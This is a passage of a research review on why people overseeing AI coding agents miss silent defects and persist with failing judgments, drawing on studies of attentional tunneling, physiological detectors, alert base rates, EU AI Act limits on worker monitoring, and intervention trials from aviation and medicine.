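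The reply also depends on overseers knowing how reliable the agent is, which they learn partly by checking. Someone who only looks at whether the tests pass will count every silent defect as a success. If five of 100 tasks have silent defects, the agent's record will still look perfect and seem to justify even less checking. An overseer could hold a mistaken belief for months this way without ignoring any evidence they had seen.

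The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems can stay alert to automation bias. An amendment has postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Knowing about a risk may not change what people do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The researchers did not ask whether people knew about automation bias, and knowing about it might have a different effect.

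### Several agents at once

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that overseers have to keep up with an agent's pace and volume and understand its decisions. Both get harder with more agents. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions going at once and checks in when necessary. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code.

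Overseers can be interrupted often. In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted around 45 seconds. If three agents each took that long and the overseer answered each at once, one would finish about every 15 seconds. Permission requests add to the interruptions. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

These conditions partly resemble the experiment by Causse and colleagues in which students missed more alarms when they had to guide a second aircraft. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. But overseers can usually let an agent wait, and 83% of the same developers said that agents had reduced their workload. Surveys of this kind also can't show whether people were under stress as laboratory researchers define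 it.

Switching between agents might also preserve a judgment. An overseer who returns to a run after ten minutes may more easily remember that it was "going fine" than recall a half-formed doubt about one file. Reading the agent's latest summary is then the quickest way to catch up. If so, people would drop more of their early doubts when supervising several agents than when supervising one. Researchers could test this by asking overseers to briefly estimate the chance of failure before and after each switch.

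### What an approval log leaves out

Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, including 30 harmful ones they should refuse. One reads every request and refuses those 30. The other refuses 30 requests that look unfamiliar, catching only three harmful ones and approving the other 27. Both approve 97% of requests, so the approval rate doesn't show which of them is judging well. Interruptions are just as ambiguous, because a person who keeps stopping an agent may be catching real mistakes or may be stuck on the belief that a working agent is broken.

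Interviews and surveys can capture only the reasons people are aware of. The robot operators who missed three alerts didn't know they had missed anything, and the chess players who kept looking at the familiar mate believed they were searching for another. Likewise, a developer can describe trusting the plan but can't list the errors they missed because of that trust. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, admitted they understood only partly or not at all.

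The transcripts that Baumann and colleagues collected are more informative than an approval log because they include what users typed. Researchers could look for sessions in which a user states a belief about the run and the agent's output later contradicts it, then count the turns until the user changes course. This would find only the beliefs that people wrote down, and it would leave out users who saw the contradiction and decided to take the risk without saying so.

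## Detecting the problem from behaviour, gaze and physiology

The robot operators who missed the battery failure did not know they had missed anything, so they could not have asked for help. Anyone who wanted to interrupt them at the right moment would have had to infer their state from observable signs. Researchers have tried to infer such states from eye movements, heart rate, brain activity and actions in an interface.

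### A classifier trained on the robot operators

*Formal Detection of Attentional Tunneling in Human Operator–Automation Interactions* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2014) describes software trained on recordings from the robot experiment. The software had three inputs: how far the operator's heart rate was above its resting level, how many areas of interest they had looked at in the last 20 seconds, and how many times a minute their gaze switched between areas. For training, the researchers labeled operators who missed the battery failure as tunneled and those who noticed it as not tunneled.

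The software, an adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system, learns rules whose conditions can be partly true. Looking at four areas in 20 seconds might count as 0.6 "few" and 0.4 "many". One rule could give an output of 1 (tunneled) for a high heart rate, few areas and rare switches, and another an output of 0 (not tunneled) for the opposite signs. Suppose an operator's heart rate is 0.8 "high", the number of areas is 0.6 "few" and switches are 0.5 "rare". The first rule then usually applies with a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24, and the second with 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04, though some versions of the method calculate strength differently. The result is the average of the two outputs weighted by strength, 0.24/0.28 or about 0.86, which rounds to "tunneled". During training, the software adjusts the boundaries between "few" and "many" and the rules' outputs to bring its results as close as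 possible to the correct answers.

The rules the classifier learned from the robot recordings agreed with earlier research. Broadly, a raised heart rate and a gaze that covered few areas of the screen and rarely switched between them indicated tunneling, while a heart rate near rest and a gaze that moved around the screen indicated its absence. On data set aside for checking, the error was 8.9%, and it fell to 1.1% when the researchers rounded each result to 0 or 1. Removing the count of areas raised the error to 21.2%, while removing heart rate raised it only to 11.8%, so most of the useful information came from the eyes. The classifier also detected tunneling in recordings from four people whose data was not used for training.

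These figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy. The training data came from 18 people. The 1.1% is a share of moments in the recordings, not of people (one person in 18 would be 5.6%), and moments from the same person resemble each other. The researchers also used the checking data to decide when to stop training, so they chose the version that did well on those data. The four-person test avoids this problem, but even a perfect score on four people is compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%.

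### Tunneling or just driving

The labels are a bigger problem. Many of the "not tunneled" examples came from operators who had received help and let go of the joystick, while the "tunneled" operators were still trying to drive. The software may therefore have partly learned to distinguish driving from waiting.

*Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2012), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives some reason to think so. It shows eye recordings from two operators. One later got help and let the robot go home. While this operator was driving, before the battery failed, long fixations (periods when the eye rests on one spot) became more common and saccades (the quick jumps between fixations) fell to almost nothing. There was nothing to miss yet, so this was ordinary concentration. The other operator, who got no help and missed the failure,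 also settled into long fixations while driving, and this pattern changed little when the alarm came.

A fairer test would compare two groups of people who are still driving, those with good reason to continue and those who have missed a reason to stop. Their gaze and heart measurements might be the same. Sensors can measure how narrow someone's attention is, but Wickens's definition requires it to be too narrow, and that depends on what is happening elsewhere, which measurements of the person's body can't show.

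### Gaze without a map of the screen

Someone has to mark areas of interest before they can be counted, which is easy on a control panel but hard on a scrolling trace. The measures in the 2012 paper were meant to work on any screen. Its software classified each moment as a blink, a saccade or one of three kinds of fixation: under 240 milliseconds, 240 to 320, or over 320. According to an older classification, the shortest fixations are too brief for a person to take in much.

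After the battery failure, operators who got no help moved their eyes more slowly on average than those who got help. The two groups also differed in the time they spent on short and in-between fixations, but not clearly in the time they spent on saccades. Regis and colleagues suggest that the helped group made larger saccades rather than more of them. The eye tracker recorded only 25 positions a second, or one every 40 milliseconds, so the category of in-between fixations spans only two frames.

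The study compared people with and without help, but some of those without help had noticed the failure by themselves. Making the video vanish would also cause people's eyes to move, whether or not they were tunneled. The results therefore show that the two groups looked at the screen differently, but they don't show that eye speed can identify a tunneled individual.

Later experiments used a different task and measured how irregular people's gaze was. In *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy* (2024), 15 volunteers did several simulated cockpit tasks at once. To encourage tunneling, the researchers added a points game to one of the tasks, giving players 15 seconds to reach each target score. They counted an episode as tunneling if the person missed an alarm and left the other tasks untouched for more than 20 seconds. About half of the volunteers had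 at least one such episode, and there were 15 episodes in total.

The researchers then calculated the sample entropy of people's horizontal gaze position. Sample entropy measures how often similar stretches of a signal diverge at the next point, so a higher value means a less predictable signal. In most cases, entropy was higher during tunneling than at other times. The paper compares averages and does not report how often the measure would identify an episode correctly. It also shows that the statistical separation between the two states depends on how the signal is filtered, so a filter chosen because it looked best on 15 episodes may work less well on new ones. *Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction as a Marker of Visual Tunneling* (Berthelot, Mazoyer and colleagues, 2019) tested a related measure in an earlier experiment with 13 people and described the results as promising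 but preliminary.

The 20-second rule labels people by their behaviour during the task, which is better than labelling them by whether they had received help. But a player who decided that the points mattered more than the alarm would also have met the definition.

### Brain signals after a missed alarm

Giraudet and colleagues found that a later brain response weakens when people miss a sound. Software can therefore use a single recording of the brain's electrical activity, taken through electrodes on the head (electroencephalography, or EEG), to try to tell whether the person noticed a particular alarm.

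Somon, Giebeler and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking cEEGrid and Solid Gel-Based Electrodes*, tested whether light equipment that a pilot might be willing to wear could detect missed sounds. They used a flexible strip of electrodes stuck around each ear and a cap with eight electrodes. Ten pilots or student pilots flew difficult approaches in a moving simulator and pulled a trigger whenever they heard the rarer of two sounds. They missed 34.7% of these sounds. Software trained separately for each pilot distinguished misses from hits with about 71% accuracy using the ear strips and 73% using the cap, compared with 50% for guessing. The ear recordings of two pilots were too noisy to use.

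In *Classification of Electrophysiological Signatures With Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Massé, Bartheye and Fabre (2022) had 24 air force students land a simulated glider while listening for a target tone. The students detected 84% of the tones in the easier part of each flight, but only 61% when they also had to count backwards in threes. Software trained for each student classified tones as detected or missed with an average accuracy of 76.4%, ranging from 57.7% to 90.5% between students. Software trained on all the students together reached 72.3% at best. These accuracies should be compared with a baseline higher than 50%, since always answering "detected" would have been right 61% of the time in the harder part.

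Some of this success may have come from detecting movement. In both experiments the software analysed the first second after each sound. People who heard the target usually pressed a button within that second, on average after 0.79 seconds in the first experiment and about 0.6 in the second. Massé and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that movement could itself be a useful marker, but a cockpit can already record whether the pilot pressed a button. Movement is unlikely to explain all of the success in the first experiment, because the pilots' brain responses to hits and misses had already diverged about half a second after the sound, before most of the presses.

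Both teams also analysed their data after the flights. Causse and colleagues warn that live detection is difficult in realistic settings because the response to a single sound is weak compared with everything else the electrodes pick up. The method also needs a signal with a precise start, such as an alarm, so it doesn't suit a suspicious line halfway down a trace.

### Estimating how much a person knows

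A system could estimate a person's situation awareness instead of detecting one missed alarm. This covers what they have perceived, whether they understand it and whether they can predict what will happen next. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, had 31 people look after several simulated aircraft systems for 24 minutes. The researchers stopped the simulation 12 times, blanked the display and asked 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tank's fuel would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds. Meanwhile, six sensors recorded brain waves, blood oxygen at the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating.

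The table shows how much of the variation in people's scores the models predicted on data not used to build them. A value of 1 would be perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Type of awareness | One model using all six sensors | Six single-sensor models combined | EEG and eye-tracking models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Understanding | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
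| Predicting | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The signals contain some information. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the recordings, none of 50 attempts did as well. But the single model's estimate of total awareness was still wrong by 0.61 standard deviations on average, while guessing the average score every time would be wrong by about 0.8 if scores follow a bell curve. Smith and colleagues say that predictions this weak may not yet be useful for intervening during real work.

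The models would probably predict less accurately for a new user. The researchers tested them on held-out moments from people whose other moments were in the training data. Some people know more than others throughout the task, and some have faster hearts or different brain rhythms, so a model can do fairly well by identifying the person. Each score was also the average of three neighbouring tests, so a held-out score shared many of its questions with scores used in training. Shuffling the scores would not reveal either problem, because it also breaks the links that cause them.

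The single model could not predict understanding at all, and understanding is what Grigorev lacked when he read the message about the destroy command. Combining separate models helped, but the estimate was still rough. EEG was the most useful sensor, but Smith and colleagues point out that it takes a long time to fit and is sensitive to movement. Movement is less of a problem for someone reading a trace at a desk than for someone flying a plane.

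A low estimate would also not explain why the person had lost track. Hamann and Carstengerdes, in *Windows into the mind* (2026), explain that mental workload and fatigue have similar effects on brain activity. Both usually strengthen a slow rhythm called theta at the front of the head. Workload tends to weaken another rhythm, alpha, towards the back, while fatigue strengthens it, so the two effects may cancel out in someone who is both overloaded and tired. The researchers tried to separate the two states with two matched experiments. One varied the difficulty of a task over about 45 minutes, and the other kept the difficulty constant for 90 minutes. Frontal EEG activity rose in both. They concluded that this activity indicates rising demand but not its cause, even in a laboratory.

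This is a difficulty for Dehais and colleagues' account, which attributes perseveration to both overload and underload. A monitor based on it would have to detect both and tell them apart, since an overloaded reviewer may need fewer agents and a bored one may need a break. Hamann and Carstengerdes suggest adding information about the situation. The same brain activity probably indicates overload if it comes with a racing heart and failure messages, and fatigue if it follows hours without any events. A review tool can record how long the session has lasted, how many agents are running and when something last failed without using physiological sensors.

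### Sensors on people checking an agent

In their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze with smart glasses, their heartbeat and breathing with a sports watch, and their typing and cursor movements. We can use these recordings to check whether the signals that looked promising in simulators are informative when the task is to find a silent defect. The table compares the tasks in which participants fixed the defect with those in which they didn't.

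| Average | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on task | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Saccades per minute | 169 | 197 |
| Size of saccades | 7.1° | 8.4° |

Time on task and pauses in typing differed most clearly between success and failure. Pauses were one of 21 typing and cursor measures, so some difference would probably have appeared by chance, but this one was too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues think people may have paused to read the code, reread the requirements or consider unusual cases. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement did not distinguish success from failure.

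Neither of the useful measures can serve as a warning as it stands. The extra minutes and pauses may come after people find the defect, while they are fixing it, so to predict a miss, researchers would have to measure how someone behaves before they find anything. Also, someone who finishes in under six minutes after a few general checks has probably not locked onto anything, so the measures may flag hasty reviewers but overlook a stubborn one who spends an hour on the wrong file.

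All three gaze differences in the table were statistically significant, but they did not persist within the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other. For these people, saccades did not differ reliably between the two tasks, and fixations were slightly *more* frequent in the task where they succeeded. The overall difference must have come largely from differences between people. Stronger programmers, for instance, may read code differently.

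The overall pattern is also the opposite of the one in the robot experiment, where a gaze that moved little was a sign of tunneling. Among the code reviewers, those who missed defects moved their eyes more, while those who found them looked at one place for longer, presumably because understanding code requires it. A detector trained on the robot operators would, if anything, have flagged the more careful reviewers.

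The heart and breathing measurements did not differ reliably between correct and faulty work or between success and failure. The pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use, and the watch mainly showed participants relaxing as the session went on. The researchers averaged these signals over whole tasks, which could have hidden a short burst of stress. The participants also had little to be stressed about, and one said afterwards that the tasks "felt low stakes". The robot operators who persisted, by contrast, were fighting a machine for control. Heart rate might be more informative for a reviewer watching an agent delete live data, but nobody has tested this.

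Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that a single threshold for everyone is unlikely to work and that future detectors should compare each person's behaviour with what is usual for them. That would require first recording each reviewer for some time.

### Most alerts could be false

Even a detector much better than any of these could raise mostly false alerts if people rarely lock on. Suppose reviewers are locked onto a failing judgment in 2% of their review minutes, and a detector catches 90% of those minutes but raises a false alert in 4% of the others. In 10,000 minutes of review, it would catch 180 of the 200 affected minutes and raise false alerts in 392 of the other 9,800. Fewer than one in three of its 572 alerts would be correct.

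The same detector looks much better in an experiment designed to produce tunneling, because tunneling is common there. The detector in the last row of the table is right 72% of the time, both in minutes with tunneling and in minutes without it, which is roughly the accuracy of the EEG software.

| Minutes affected | Affected minutes caught | False alarms in other minutes | Alerts that are right |
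|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 4% | 96% |
| 20% | 90% | 4% | 85% |
| 2% | 90% | 4% | 31% |
| 2% | 72% | 28% | 5% |

For half of the alerts to be right when 2% of minutes are affected, the first detector's false alarm rate would have to fall from 4% to 1.8%. Waiting for two alerts in a row would be less effective than it would be if errors in neighbouring minutes were independent. If a reviewer's heart rate is high because they ran up the stairs, for example, the detector will be wrong for several consecutive minutes. With independent errors, it would catch 81% of affected pairs of minutes and raise false alarms in only 0.16% of unaffected pairs, so about nine in ten double alerts would be right.

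Nobody knows the real percentage for people who review agents, and 2% is only a guess. The real percentage may be far higher while an agent is failing than in an ordinary hour. If so, turning the detector on only after a test has failed, or before an irreversible command, would make a larger share of its alerts correct with the same sensors.

Alerts can be useful even if most of them are false. If someone can dismiss a false alert in 20 seconds, the 392 false ones take up about 130 minutes, or 1.3% of the review time, which is worthwhile if one of the correct alerts saves a database. The danger is that people stop reading them. Hamann and Carstengerdes expect pilots to lose trust quickly in a system that intervenes without good reason, and people who review agents already approve dozens of requests without much thought. They could easily start dismissing alerts the same way if most are wrong.

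### Looking for signs in the review itself

A review tool may not need body sensors. In *Classification of Attentional Tunneling Through Behavioral Indices*, Kortschot and Jamieson (2020) set out to recognise tunneling solely from people's actions in an interface. This approach suits agent review because the software can already log which files someone opens, what they search for, which commands they run and when they approve a step. But none of the detectors described so far was trained on people who had locked onto a judgment about an agent. The following signs are untested proposals.

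One sign that an overseer has locked onto a failing judgment is that they keep rereading the same part of the trace while leaving other relevant parts unopened. This is the closest equivalent to looking at few areas of interest in gaze data. It would flag an engineer who blames the network and opens only the network logs, but it would also wrongly flag someone who rereads a difficult passage because the answer is there. Counting unopened files is more useful than counting rereadings, provided the tool can roughly identify which files matter.

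Another sign is a verdict that stays the same after contrary evidence appears. This follows from the definition of perseveration, but the tool would need both the verdict and a way to recognise the evidence. It could get the verdict by occasionally asking the overseer how likely the run is to be failing. Recognising the evidence is harder, and if software can detect that a line in the trace contradicts the overseer's view, it can show them the line and has little need to diagnose their state of mind. An unchanged verdict can also be correct, as with the overseer who starts out 98% sure and rightly lets two anomalies pass.

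A third sign is that the overseer keeps checking but never tries a new kind of check. The programming experiment offers some support for this, because general checks alone almost never led to a fix. But the researchers had planted the defects themselves, so they knew which checks were relevant. They also sorted the messages and test code by hand, and two of them agreed on 75% of a sample. Software reviewing unfamiliar work would have no information about whether there was a defect or where it was, but it could still detect that somebody had rerun the same test five times.

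These signs would miss people who keep changing their explanation but never consider the right one, because their logs would show many files and many kinds of checks, just as a careful reviewer's would.

It would help to know whether an overseer never opened the evidence or opened it and drew the wrong conclusion. Li, Li and Lyu are working on a similar question in air traffic control, using controllers' gaze to sort missed warnings into types based on situation awareness theory. A review tool's log can show with near certainty which evidence nobody opened, but it can't show as reliably which evidence someone opened and misunderstood. Hamann and Carstengerdes point out that pilots can look at an instrument without processing what it shows.

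Testing any of this requires labels that don't depend on the signs. The method of Smith and colleagues could supply them. Researchers would pause the review at random moments, hide the screen and ask what the agent is doing, what else might explain the trace and how likely the run is to be failing. They could then see whether the log from the preceding minutes predicted the answers, and test the result on people whose data they had not used. The questions might make people reconsider, so researchers would have to ask some reviewers only once, at the end.

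### Watching the overseer

A system that detects lapses in oversight also monitors employees. Brain, heart and gaze recordings can reveal illness, tiredness or a hangover, and a log of every file opened can be used to measure productivity. A manager who received the alerts would see which reviewers the software had flagged as unreliable, even though more than two-thirds of the alerts in the illustration above were wrong.

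Monitoring could also damage the behaviour it is meant to protect. Participants in the programming experiment were more likely to succeed when they spent longer on a task and more of the time not typing. An employer who treats pauses in typing as idleness would push reviewers to work faster and type more. Reviewers who know that the software checks for unopened files can open every file without reading it.

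Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their face, voice or heartbeat, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety. The Act's preamble says that "emotion" does not include physical states such as pain or fatigue, and gives the example of detecting tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. Attentional tunneling is a state of attention, so a detector for it probably falls outside the ban. A detector that infers that a reviewer is anxious or frustrated is much more likely to fall under it, and the employer would have to argue that reviewing software is a matter of safety. That argument is easier to make for an agent that controls a power station than for one that edits a website.

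Tracking which files a reviewer has opened uses no biometric data and infers no emotions, so it avoids the ban. But the Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, and the duties for these systems have been postponed to December 2027. An employer could avoid much of the intrusion by running the software on the reviewer's own computer, showing alerts only to the reviewer and deleting the recordings at the end of the session. Researchers still have to find out whether such alerts are right, so they would then need volunteers who agree to keep their recordings.

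## Trials of interventions

Even if a detector correctly flags a stuck overseer, the overseer still needs help getting unstuck. Researchers have tried changing what people see, how they train, who else reviews the work, and what they must do before accepting an AI's answer. Only a few of these trials tested people who were already persisting with a failing plan. Most measured something related, such as whether people noticed an alert.

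### Taking the display away

Dehais and colleagues argue in their 2019 review that the cascades of alarms in an emergency make things worse, though designers usually respond to a missed warning by adding another. A person has to perceive an alarm, attend to it, understand it, decide whether it is valid and choose a response, and a louder sound helps only at the start. A cognitive countermeasure, like the vanishing video in the robot experiment, is meant to free the person's attention first.

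In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron (2003) tested an intervention on pilots in a flight simulator. The idea came from an earlier experiment in which ten pilots had to manage their fuel. One pilot was convinced that a certain waypoint was the refuelling area, although the cockpit map showed that it was not. When the fuel level didn't rise, he concluded that he had missed the waypoint and kept flying back to it until the fuel ran out.

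In the main trial, 19 pilots flew from Blagnac airport in Toulouse to nearby Francazal, where fog made landing dangerous. The right decision was to return to Blagnac. Pilots who persisted tended to concentrate on the instrument that showed them the route to Francazal. For 12 of the pilots, after they had circled Francazal at least twice, an experimenter blacked out that instrument for a few seconds. Two short messages appeared in its place. One warned that landing was dangerous, and the other directed the pilot to the central display, where a longer message explained the problem and advised flying back.

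| | No help (7 pilots) | Helped (12 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Flew back to Blagnac | 0 | 9 |
| Landed by luck through a gap in the fog | 3 | 1 |
| Crashed | 4 | 2 |

Two of the three helped pilots who carried on said they had done so on purpose, to test the simulator. The third said he was obsessed with landing and had not noticed any of the messages. (A thirteenth helped pilot flew a different scenario, with an engine failure, and landed at once at the airfield the message suggested. The only pilot to face the engine failure without help didn't notice it and crashed.)

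These pilots were already persisting when the experimenter stepped in, whereas in the robot experiment the help came at the same time as the failure. This trial is therefore the most direct evidence that a countermeasure can end perseveration. If the help had made no difference, all nine successes would have fallen in the helped group by chance only about one time in 400.

However, the two groups may have differed from the start. The paper does not describe random assignment. Five of the seven unaided pilots crashed or landed after one circuit, while every helped pilot was still circling after two. Unless the experimenters counted circuits differently in the two groups, the helped pilots may have been more cautious before they got help.

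The help also included the answer, because an experimenter who knew the right decision instructed the pilots to take it. A pilot can obey a clear instruction without revising their own judgment. Pilots ignored the first version of the message, "Don't land", because they thought it was a bug in the simulator. When the experimenters changed it to "Fly back to Blagnac", pilots followed it at once. Dehais and colleagues' review mentions a preliminary study that went further and halved response times by showing people a short video of the action they needed to take, such as pulling the stick.

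Dehais and colleagues suggest that the longer a pilot persists, the harder it is to break their fixation. This could well be true, but they base it on one pilot, the one obsessed with landing, who had made five circuits by the time the help came.

### Would a better alarm do?

The robot experiment did not establish whether removing the video worked better than a conspicuous alarm would have. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014) came closer to testing this in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*. They asked 30 air traffic specialists, mostly engineers but including five controllers, to guide an aircraft along a route on a large screen and to click on any other aircraft that displayed an alert. Each participant received eight alerts in each of five designs.

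| Alert design | Alerts missed, out of 240 | Accuracy at guiding the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Red text | 20 | Little affected |
| Blinking red text | 21 | Little affected |
| Yellow chevrons pulsing around the aircraft | 0 | Little affected |
| Circles closing in on the aircraft | 0 | Lower |
| Rest of the screen darkened for up to 20 seconds | 0 | Lower |

Controllers already used both kinds of red text at work, with blinking text for the most urgent conflicts. Participants noticed the chevrons as reliably as the darkened screen, though slightly more slowly, and the chevrons did not harm performance on the main task. Participants found the darkened screen impossible to miss, but said that it was hard to resume their work afterwards and that two alerts at once would be difficult to manage. Imbert and colleagues would reserve the darkened screen for the gravest emergencies, such as an imminent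 crash.

The participants were hardly tunneling, though, because they expected alerts, received 40 of them in about 20 minutes, and had been told to deal with them before anything else. They also didn't have to give up a plan. The pulsing chevrons might work less well on someone who is absorbed in a problem and expects no interruption.

*Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020) tested a milder design on 22 experienced controllers. Whenever an alert appeared in heavy simulated traffic, the whole screen turned faintly orange-red for 0.3 seconds, but everything on it stayed readable. The controllers detected 69.4% of the alerts with the flash and 57.9% without it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. They also responded about three seconds faster with the flash, and their performance on the main task did not measurably decline.

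The researchers deliberately did not explain the flash. Half of the controllers worked out its purpose, and they detected 91.7% of the alerts that came with it. The other half detected 47.0% and thought the flash was a fault or an attempt to distract them, much as the pilots had taken "Don't land" for a bug. Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that controllers need training in what the flash means. This is sensible, but the comparison can't show how much training would help, because controllers who are good at spotting alerts would have had more chances to connect the flash with them.

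### A drill for startled pilots

A display can interrupt a pilot only if its designers foresaw the problem, so airlines have also looked for ways to train pilots to interrupt themselves. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a drill called COOL. The pilot calms down by taking a deep breath and relaxing the shoulders and hands, observes by reading out the basic instruments, outlines a hypothesis about the problem, and leads by making a plan and carrying it out.

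Twelve airline pilots learned the drill, and 12 others heard about startle and surprise but got no drill. Each then flew a small aircraft alone through four emergencies in a moving simulator. In one, a flap stuck on one side, and in another, cargo slid to the tail at take-off. The other two partly resembled Flight 447: one involved a false stall warning after a bird strike, and the other an airspeed reading that became increasingly inaccurate. The researchers had set criteria for good performance in advance.

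| Average share of criteria met | With the drill | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 54.6% | 77.5% |
| Identifying the problem | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Later decisions | 59.6% | 34.4% |

The pilots who used the drill made more cautious decisions, which can protect someone who is still mistaken. After the cargo slid, for example, five of 11 flew higher than their instructions required, to leave a margin for error, compared with one of 11 in the other group. But in each emergency, equal numbers of pilots in the two groups identified the problem. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the drill makes people drop a wrong explanation sooner, although with 12 pilots in each group it could have missed a modest effect.

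The drill also had a drawback. When the cargo slid back, the nose rose sharply and the pilot had to push it down at once. The instructors had stressed that flying the aircraft came first, yet of the eight pilots in this position whose voice recordings survived, five began reading out instruments before they had recovered, one of them while the aircraft was still stalling. The recordings show hardly any pilots doing this in the other emergencies, so starting the drill too early can't explain all of the poorer flying. Landman and colleagues suggest making "fly" the first step, and note that the pilots may have been too keen to use a drill they had just learned and knew the experimenters were studying.

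An overseer's equivalent of flying the aircraft first is to stop the agent, or at least block its next irreversible command, before trying to diagnose the problem. An overseer who takes a deep breath and rereads the trace while the agent keeps deleting files makes the same mistake as those five pilots.

Dehais and colleagues also discuss ways to improve people's general flexibility, such as practising cognitive tests, mindfulness meditation and donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Pilots who took donepezil for 30 days handled simulated emergencies slightly better, but the review raises strong ethical objections to giving it to healthy people. The results also concern general ability rather than the specific skill of dropping a failing plan at the right moment.

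### Telling people to consider the alternative

An easier remedy is to ask people to think about how they might be wrong, a technique called "considering the alternative". *Debiasing visual pilots' weather-related decision making* (2017) tested it on pilots deciding whether to continue a flight into worsening weather, and found that it reduced neither anchoring nor confirmation bias. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a useful effect, so the null result is informative. Walmsley's doctoral thesis, *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions* (2016), reports that the same technique was largely unsuccessful with 101 pilots, and also covers a third bias, judging decisions by how they turned out. The thesis and the article very probably report the same research and should count as one result.

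Walmsley's pilots answered a questionnaire rather than flying an aircraft. The advice would presumably be harder to follow in a real emergency, so its failure in the questionnaire is a bad sign. But people may also think less carefully when answering a questionnaire than when their lives are at risk.

Such advice probably fails because it leaves people to find the alternative themselves, and people who have fixed on one idea are bad at this even when they try, as the chess players were. A tool could instead supply a specific alternative, but this could make people more doubtful in general. When Recchia and colleagues gave people arguments for both answers, the arguments mostly seemed to have that effect.

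### A second reader who knows the first answer

Four military pilots in the fog trial said the messages were close to what a human co-pilot would have suggested. Human colleagues are the older remedy, which has also failed. The flight engineer on Flight 173 and a nurse in Elaine Bromiley's operating theatre both spoke up but did not change the outcome. One hope is that someone who has not shared the work or the belief will see the problem more clearly and be harder to dismiss.

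A newcomer's judgment is independent only until they learn the first person's opinion. Joann Elmore and colleagues measured the influence of a first opinion in a randomised trial with dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples. Healio (2022) reports that 149 pathologists took part and made 5,322 interpretations. Each interpreted one of five sets of 18 skin biopsies in two phases, according to *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). In the first phase they saw no earlier diagnosis. More than a year later they saw the same images with a diagnosis from another experienced specialist.

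Seeing an earlier diagnosis pulled dermatopathologists towards it, whether it was more or less severe than their own. According to Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022), it led some to abandon correct diagnoses, and it influenced even those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not affect them. Most of the pathologists preferred to see the first opinion. The researchers advise withholding it when an independent opinion is wanted. AJMC's *Second opinions likely influenced by initial dermatopathology diagnosis* quotes their caution about the saying that two heads are better than one.

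A second reviewer who knows the first verdict is still useful. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of an agent's faults and their misses are independent. Then 9% of the faults will get past both. If the second reviewer instead adopts the first one's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half, 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 19.5%, will get past both. That is still better than the 30% a single reviewer misses, but telling the second reviewer the verdict has halved the benefit.

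Independent reviewers also raise more false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of good runs, a good run has a 19% chance of being rejected by at least one of them, compared with 14.5% if the second reviewer knows the first's verdict and follows it half the time. The 9% is a best case, because some defects are hard for everyone to find. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a second participant would often have failed to run the revealing test for the same reason as the first.

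Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents, mainly to protect their attention, but they have not tested this. Rotation would also bring in people without a settled view of the run, though much of that benefit would be lost if the outgoing overseer wrote "going fine so far" in the handover note.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Doctors use "diagnostic time-outs" to make themselves reconsider, and researchers have adapted the idea to AI advice under the name cognitive forcing. For example, the interface might delay the AI's answer or make people commit to their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two that only explained the AI's suggestion, and with no AI. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a forcing design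 than with an explanation alone. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, and the benefit was larger for those who enjoy effortful thinking, so forcing may be least helpful to a tired reviewer with a long queue.

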